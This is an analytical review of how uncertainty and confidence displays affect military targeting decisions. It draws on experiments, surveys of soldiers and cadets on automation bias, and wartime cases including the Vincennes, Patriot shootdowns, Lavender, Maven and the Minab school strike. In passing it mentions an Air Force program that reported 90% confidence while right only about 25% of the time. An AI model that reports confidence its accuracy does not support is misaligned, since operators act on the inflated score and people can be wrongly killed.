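*Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (Korporaal et al., 2020) reports an experiment that varied both the time available and whether maps showed uncertainty. Thirty-four volunteers with no relevant background played rescue helicopter pilots and chose among six landing sites on a map. They had to find the site closest to the injured person that avoided steep slopes, cables and ski lifts. On half the maps, dots marked areas where the slope might be off by more than five degrees. Half the volunteers had a 25-second limit per map, with a countdown on the screen.

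Neither the dots nor the limit significantly changed accuracy, and about 89% of all answers were correct. The dots did change which correct site people chose, multiplying the odds of choosing a flatter site over a closer one by 3.9. Someone who chose the flatter site half the time without the dots would choose it about 80% of the time with them. The researchers attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain. A flatter site gives more protection against an error in the slope data, but the injured person waits longer.

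Without a time limit, people spent about 4.2 seconds longer on maps with dots. With the limit, they spent only about 0.2 seconds longer, but preferred flatter sites just as much. They may have simply avoided the dotted areas instead of working out how much the error mattered. An operator in a hurry could similarly avoid any faded symbol or treat any doubtful track as a threat.

The finding that accuracy didn't change is weak, because the experiment can rule out an enormous effect but not a serious one. The 95% interval for the effect of the time limit runs from 0.30 to 2.07 times the odds of a correct answer. Starting from 89% accuracy, the time limit could have lowered accuracy to about 71%, raised it to about 95%, or had any effect in between. For the dots, the range is about 78% to 92%.

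The researchers also left out answers that came too late, though a late answer is a failure for an air defence crew when a missile is approaching. After they removed the first map as practice, the hurried group had answered 233 of 255 maps in time. If 89% of those answers were correct, the group solved about 82% of all its maps.

Participants with a time limit reported no more distress or worry than those without one. Korporaal and colleagues define time pressure as a limit that causes stress, so they may have tested a time limit without much pressure. They describe an earlier landing experiment by Wilkening and Fabrikant in which people did best under medium time pressure and worst under high pressure. A mild limit can make people concentrate, while a severe one can leave them too little time to read the map.

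Korporaal's experiment supports the expectation that people with less time spend less of it on displayed uncertainty, but not the stronger claim that they still use the uncertainty information well. The air defence experiment doesn't test that claim because it compared displays, not deadlines. Testing whether time pressure makes an uncertainty display less useful takes far more people than testing the display alone. If each combination of display and deadline had a separate group, the study would need about 500 operators to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the display's effect. Having each operator use both displays under both deadlines would require far fewer operators and is probably the only practical way to test real crews.

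## Surveys of soldiers and officer cadets

A simulator study usually tests a few dozen operators, while a questionnaire can reach thousands of people and cover weapons that nobody has fielded. Some surveys ask soldiers how certain a machine would have to be before they acted. Others give people a simple identification task on a screen and record whether they change their answers after getting advice.

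### How much confidence soldiers ask for

*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on four questionnaires that researchers at the US Army's Armaments Center gave out online and at mock battles and live-fire exercises between December 2023 and September 2024. Most of the respondents were American soldiers.

In one questionnaire, 22 soldiers stated how much confidence an AI system would have to report before they acted. Its 18 questions covered three targets (a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle) at different stages of an engagement. In a pilot questionnaire, 10 soldiers answered questions about several scenarios under two rules of engagement. "Weapons tight" lets troops fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, while "weapons free" lets them fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly.

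The soldiers required at least 60% confidence, and the means ranged from 70% to 80%. The published summary doesn't separate these figures by target, stage or rules of engagement, so it doesn't show whether soldiers required more confidence to shoot a person than a robot. Mezzacappa and colleagues urge caution because so few people answered. If answers typically differed from the mean by 15 percentage points, the margin of error would be about 7 points for a mean from 22 soldiers and 11 points for a mean from 10.

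An average across stages can also mislead. Suppose a soldier says they need 60% confidence for three early stages, such as detecting and tracking a vehicle, and 90% for three later stages that end in firing. The mean is 75%, but this soldier would never fire at 75%. Requiring 60% also seems far too strict for the early stages, since even a 5% chance of a launcher can justify turning a camera towards a vehicle.

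A threshold for firing also implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Under the rule for an ideal operator, someone who fires at 75% treats a wrongful attack as three times as bad as letting a real target go, and someone who fires at 90% treats it as nine times as bad. The soldiers gave only percentages and might not have endorsed the ratios these imply.

### Required accuracy is a different demand

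Another questionnaire asked 88 soldiers for written advice to engineers developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. Respondents wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe. Some proposed 100% accuracy in identifying friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire.

These answers are consistent with the lower confidence figures, because a system's accuracy is an average over outputs with high and low confidence. Suppose calibrated software labels 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them with a score of 0.70, 200 with 0.85 and 700 with 0.98. About 926 labels are correct, so the software meets the demand for 90% accuracy. A soldier who acts on every label scored 0.70 or above will still act on about 30 wrong labels among the 100 scored 0.70.

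A demand for 90% accuracy also does not specify which errors are acceptable. In the village from the interrogator example, where one person in ten was an enemy, software that never reported an enemy would be 90% accurate.

A confidence threshold offers no protection if the score is uncalibrated. The Air Force's experimental program reported 90% confidence but was accurate only about 25% of the time, and it would still have satisfied a soldier who asked for 80%. The soldiers were also stating the confidence the AI would have to report, not the probability that it was right. A soldier who suspected the software of exaggerating could have asked for 80% while being content with a real probability of 60%. Developers therefore can't simply program the survey's averages into a weapon. They would first have to find out what probability soldiers want, then which raw score corresponds to it where the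 weapon will operate.

Some of the soldiers' other requests would help more. They asked for a system's past success and failure rates in similar missions and for test results from disinterested third parties. Success rates from similar missions are closer than a general accuracy figure to the predictive value an operator needs. The soldiers also asked for a display of system status, an emergency stop and controls that don't overload the senses (Mezzacappa, 2025, *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*).

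Mezzacappa and colleagues say their own questions were too hard to read and didn't distinguish clearly enough between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. They recommend asking soldiers about specific systems after hands-on use, to reduce what they call "abstract theoretical speculations".

Measurement problems can remain even when soldiers use the equipment themselves. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data that the same laboratory collected from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top war game to live fire. One exercise ended when all three drones had broken. When the researchers analysed which answers on their new trust questionnaire tended to go together, some of the groupings made so little sense that they doubted whether this version clearly measured trust.

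### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can cause errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to follow one's own judgment over a system's advice despite evidence that the system would do better.

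Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak automation bias, in which people don't consult easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Suppose a machine identifies an object as a launcher. A crew that reports a launcher without looking at the camera image shows weak bias. A crew that looks, sees a farm trailer and still reports a launcher shows strong bias. A low confidence score might prompt a crew to check the image, but this wouldn't help with strong bias because the crew has already seen it.

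In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both tendencies in roughly 1,000 adults from each of nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail. They practised on five clear pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden.

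After most answers, participants received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their minds. The high-confidence message said that the adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, while the low-confidence message said that it was still in testing and training. Neither message gave a percentage, so the experiment tested a general statement about the adviser, like one in a manual, rather than a separate score for each aircraft.

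People changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, describing it as high-confidence raised this rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. The description had a larger effect on people with above-average trust in AI.

Switching also varied with people's background in AI, measured by an index of their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate of switching after an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as slight aversion to algorithms among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and more balanced use among those who know a lot.

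But switching is an error only when the advice is wrong. The appendix has more direct evidence on accuracy. Among people who had done poorly during practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. But few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions perfectly.

Participants' practice scores averaged 2.65 out of 5, or 53%, when guessing would average 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an extensively tested adviser, so much of the switching may have been sensible given what participants knew.

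### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 repeat of the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers correct | 77% | 52% |
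| Switched after high-confidence advice | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after low-confidence advice | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also responded to the description of the adviser's testing, which hardly affected the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The overall switching rates in the paper's summary tables, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, are about twice those in its text, but the cadets switched less often in both.

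The paper treats the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and finds no difference between the groups. This measure probably includes many people whose first answer was already correct. The percentages are based on 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public, about the number of easier rounds that included AI advice of any kind. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would count as averse.

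The same counts allow a rough estimate of how often people switched to correct advice. If half of the advice was correct, cadets and the public both switched after about one correct recommendation in ten. But the cadets probably had fewer mistakes to fix. If first answers were as accurate as practice answers, cadets corrected about half of their mistakes when the algorithm gave the right answer, and the public about a fifth. A slightly uneven split between correct and wrong advice would change these estimates a lot. If they are roughly right, they support the view that cadets used advice better than the public did and that the paper's measure of aversion obscures this.

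### Were the cadets better calibrated?

The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice in this experiment was correct, so about half of it was wrong however the adviser was described. Cadets who switched more readily for an "extensively tested" algorithm were reasonable to do so, since testing usually improves a system, but its advice was no better. The result shows that cadets notice and believe a statement about testing, but it can't show that they would notice if the statement were false.

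The cadets may also have resisted wrong advice because they were good at the task. They got 77% of practice answers right, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves have less reason to defer to advice. The cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Someone who can identify 75% of aircraft would get three or fewer of the five right more than a third of the time, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the difference in skill.

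The experiment gives little support to the idea that West Point's teaching about AI explains the difference. The cadets scored much higher on AI background (0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1), but AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in the same adjusted analysis. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove an effect of training.

The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets volunteered from one introductory course in exchange for a little course credit, and 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey. The course is compulsory, so the invitation reached a broad range of cadets, but those who accepted may have been more diligent than the rest. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made AI widely discussed. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology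 and that the average person still knows little about AI. This reply supports the comparison of skill better than the comparison of trust, because three years of news and daily use could have changed trust in either direction. A survey of American civilian students in 2025 would have removed the differences in country and year, and a comparison of new cadets with those about to graduate would have been better evidence about training.

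Neither group worked in conditions much like a weapon crew's. The time limit applied to the first identification, and neither paper describes one for deciding whether to follow the advice. Participants read a sentence on a questionnaire instead of watching a live display, they had no other task, and their mistakes harmed nobody. The design also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants without advice had no chance to change their answers.

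### From answers to behaviour

Stated trust in automation is a weak guide to whether people depend on it. According to a presentation published by the National Academies, the correlation between trust and dependence is positive but often low. For example, people use automation they distrust when they are overloaded, and ignore automation they trust when they enjoy doing the task themselves.

Military culture may also shape the answers. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges answered a survey that varied the features of an AI used in strategic decisions. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports that greater precision and a degree of human control raised their trust. He also warns that social expectations probably have a powerful effect in the military, where leaders set the norms for adopting new technology. An officer who knows that the approved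 answer is "keep a human in control" may give that answer regardless of what they would do with 40 tracks on the screen.

Survey experiments come closer to measuring behaviour because they record choices, and random assignment shows that the wording of a message caused a change. Preference surveys are better for finding out what information soldiers want and which thresholds are worth testing. Neither can establish the score at which a soldier would fire. In the headset experiment by Gardony and colleagues, hurried soldiers with the dot gauge were wrong in about a third of their "enemy" calls about distant figures in unblended camouflage, so they acted on less certainty than the surveyed soldiers said they needed on average.

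Researchers could ask soldiers for the lowest confidence score at which they would fire, then give them calibrated scores in a simulator and record the lowest score at which each one does fire. A soldier who says 80% but fires at 60% needs different training from one who says 80% but waits for 95%.

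## Records of systems used in war

Wartime records cover decisions that killed people, whereas participants in the simulators and surveys knew that nobody would die. In a few cases, investigators have reconstructed what the crew's screens showed. These cases can reveal how much certainty a screen conveyed, what else the operator could have checked, and sometimes whether a different display might have changed the decision.

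### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. About 290 people died. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) uses the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to reconstruct the seven minutes between the first radar contact and the missile's impact.

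The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft accurately, but crew members supplied its identity. An operator first entered it as "unknown-assumed enemy". About three minutes later, the identification supervisor reported a military transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters were known to use. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another crew member labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen shared by the captain and his senior officers. The label could hold 24 characters, enough to include "possible". But General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, quotes the supervisor as saying more firmly that the code "breaks as F-14", so the doubt may have been lost before anyone typed the label.

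The military code probably came from an aircraft other than the airliner. The device that read transponders received replies from one area, which the operator had to move to follow an aircraft. The supervisor left that area near Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The Aegis computer never attached the military code to the airliner and recorded only the airliner's own code, a type that civilian aircraft use and military aircraft can also send.

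The crew could have checked the airliner's altitude on small readouts on the operators' consoles. The ship's data showed the airliner climbing steadily, but in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, crew members reported that it was descending. The large screen couldn't show altitude. The captain was following the gunboats and relied on his air warfare officer, who passed on the reports without looking at the readout directly in front of him.

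Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. Navy medical officers suggested that a crew member under stress, convinced that he was tracking an F-14, unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The investigators also thought he might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation. The captain asked about the track by its old number, 4474, which by then belonged to another aircraft. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of that other aircraft.

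The 1988 report says that track numbers were not mixed up, because no other aircraft shared the airliner's new number, 4131. However, its own timeline shows that an operator selected 4474 about two minutes before the launch and found an object 110 nautical miles away, moving at 448 knots. The later explanation is therefore plausible, and if it is right, the system displayed accurate data for an aircraft other than the one the operator meant to check.

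Recent experience may also have led the crew to underestimate the base rate of airliners. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July, or more than 250 a day.

In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner but the crew rejected this output. The official investigation doesn't support that account. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to judge this.

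Aegis held accurate data on the aircraft's speed, climb and transponder code. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on that data alone. But the crew entered the aircraft's identity as "unknown-assumed enemy" and then "F-14", so the system gave them no "airliner" identification to reject. They neglected the machine's altitude reading and put too much trust in its reading of a stray military code.

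Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the track would have remained "assumed hostile" and the captain would have had the same duty to defend his ship. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The tapes can't settle the disagreement, because they don't show what the captain and two senior officers on board did at their consoles. Crowe and the investigators recommended finding a way to show altitude on the large screen.

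The crew of the frigate Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, saw the same climb. Two of them took the aircraft for a civilian flight, and their captain judged it no threat. But the displays weren't the only difference between Sides and the Vincennes. The airliner was on course to pass Sides, not to fly straight at it, and Sides wasn't in the gun battle. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the captain of Sides didn't pass on his assessment because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

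### Friendly aircraft classified as missiles

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile. According to *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a discussion thread that reproduces part of the British findings, the computer's criteria for such missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met them as it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

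Broad criteria can produce a very low PPV. Suppose every real missile meets the criteria, but so does one friendly flight in 1,000. If the battery tracks 5,000 friendly flights for each real missile, it will label five friendly aircraft as missiles for each missile it labels correctly, a PPV of 17%. A score for how well the flight path fitted the criteria might not have helped, because the Tornado's path did fit them.

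The battery was operating on its own, and its crew had little else to check. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's failure to identify itself electronically was a contributory factor. FlightGlobal (2004) reports a suspected power failure in the Tornado's identification equipment, although the equipment seemed to the aircraft's crew to be working normally. As with the rifle interrogator, a missing reply didn't prove that the target was hostile.

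The displayed identity clearly mattered, because the crew fired under rules for self-defence against anti-radiation missiles. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. A sign that the label was provisional might have encouraged them to wait, but if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

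In a second Patriot shootdown, on 2 April, two missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Tornado inquiry gives a clearer account of how a classification led to a launch.

Faulty identification equipment also contributed when the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the ship's data link and identification system had been failing for weeks. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, some identification data on the screens were out of date or missing, and the crew didn't clearly understand which functions were working. A missing "friend" reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile when the receiver may be broken. A confidence score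 on the track would not reveal the fault unless the software could detect it.

### Lavender and its threshold

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Commanders set the threshold above which a person became a potential target, and at its peak the list reportedly held 37,000 people. A manual check of several hundred names found errors in about 10%. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, often checking only that the target was male.

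The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing 2024 reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds to check a target was probably wrong. They say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted, which is consistent with commanders choosing a threshold.

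An invented example shows what such a choice does.

| Threshold | People listed | Militants listed | Others listed | Share listed wrongly | Share wrong among those just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% | |
| 80 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 6,000 | 30% | 50% |
| 70 | 40,000 | 18,000 | 22,000 | 55% | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 doubles the number of militants on the list but multiplies the number of non-militants by 22. An error rate of 10%, measured at a threshold of 90, no longer applies once commanders choose 80. The overall error rate also hides how weak the evidence is near the threshold. At a threshold of 80, 30% of the people on the list are not militants, but the share rises to half among those who scored between 80 and 89. A reviewer who sees names without scores can't tell these people from those who scored 99.

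If the reported 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The number would be higher if officers measured that rate when the threshold was stricter. The number also depends on who counts as a militant. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name. Checking that a target is male would catch few of these errors.

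The length of the review matters because a careful review can make up for a loose threshold. If commanders choose a threshold of 80 and reviewers remove two-thirds of the wrong names without removing any militants, the list falls to 16,000 people, 12.5% of them wrongly listed. If a hurried review removes only 5% of the wrong names, 29% of the list is still wrong. Records of how often reviewers rejected a name, and how long they took, would help settle the dispute, but the Israeli military hasn't published them.

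### Maven in operations

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson says that the Maven Smart System now takes in more than 179 data feeds. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and about 5,000 afterwards. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in which the software identified potential targets and moved them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Neither account mentions a confidence score on the screen.

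Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to accept it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little information about why the machine had flagged them. This may have been automation bias, but Manson gives no error rate, so we can't tell from this account. If 98 of every 100 suggestions were right, accepting nearly all of them could have been reasonable. The lack of reasons is a problem either way, because it left him little basis for picking out the wrong ones.

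The number of targets also limits how carefully anyone can check them. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If 20 people each spent 12 hours a day only reviewing targets, they would have about 14 minutes per target for 1,000 targets a day, or 3 minutes per target for 5,000. The actual staffing for the Iran war may be quite different, but reviewing five times as many targets a day, with the same time for each, would take five times the staff.

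An earlier strike shows that a correct detection can still lead to an attack on the wrong people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on Manson's book to describe the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

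If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a score of 99% would have been justified. But the commander needed to know whether the people inside were a threat, which the detection couldn't show.

Shabibi's investigation, published in November 2026, focuses mainly on Somalia, where Maven's algorithms arrived in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased after they arrived and found no evidence that they reduced it. This is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the number of US strikes that used its algorithms remains classified, and other things may have changed at the same time, such as the number of strikes or the rules for approving them.

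The civilian death toll in Somalia is also disputed. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, which relays reporting by the Guardian, reports US Africa Command has confirmed only six civilian deaths over years of operations there. Airwars estimates up to 170, from 103 suspected incidents. A comparison of harm before and after Maven's arrival could depend heavily on which count it used.

American officials stress that people make the final decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and a Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, as Lyngaas reports. Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

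Both positions can be true, because a person can approve every target without having enough time or evidence to find the wrong ones. The witnesses' warning is plausible given the number of targets, but it doesn't measure how often targeters approve a wrong target.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The building had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall separated it from the rest of the site sometime between 2013 and 2016.

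The reports point to outdated target data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. In 2019, an analyst noted changes at the site in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. It is unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check that the intelligence behind a target is accurate.

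Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that it wasn't yet clear whether AI had played any role in the error, and the Pentagon was still investigating. The Decoder's headline connects the missed note with AI target selection, and the article says that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this doesn't show that Claude or Maven selected the school. These reports contain no evidence that a recognition score contributed.

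The strike is still relevant to confidence displays because a confidence score doesn't account for errors in the records behind a target. Suppose software compares a new image with a database entry and gives a 99% probability that it shows the listed building. If one in ten entries of that age is out of date, the probability that the building is still a military one is only about 89%, even if the 99% score for the match is perfectly calibrated.

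The display could show the age of the entry and its images beside the score. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery for the school was seven years old. A commander who saw that figure wouldn't have known that the building had become a school, but would have had a reason to ask for a new image. Some targeting experts also want software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person.

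### Limits of case evidence

None of these cases has a proper comparison group. Investigators can't rerun the Vincennes engagement with altitude on the large screen, or give the Patriot crew a graded label. They can show that a crew lacked a particular piece of information, but they can only judge whether the crew would have used it in the time available. Investigators also know how the event ended, which can make the overlooked evidence seem more obvious than it was.

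Failures are also much more likely than successes to produce a detailed public record. A crew that doubts a wrong label and holds fire may leave no public record. Suppose operators follow a display in 95% of decisions and are equally likely to make a fatal error whether or not they follow it. About 95% of fatal errors will then involve an operator who followed the display. Someone who read only the accident reports might blame the display, even though following it did not make fatal errors more likely.

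Secrecy makes it hard to correct for this. The Vincennes report is unusually detailed, but the published version omits many passages, including most of the rules of engagement. For Lavender and Maven, outsiders depend on interviews, official statements and demonstrations. To find out whether a score helped, researchers would need logs of what the screen showed, how long the operator looked, what the operator decided and what the target turned out to be. Even an army with complete logs may never learn what the targets it didn't attack really were.
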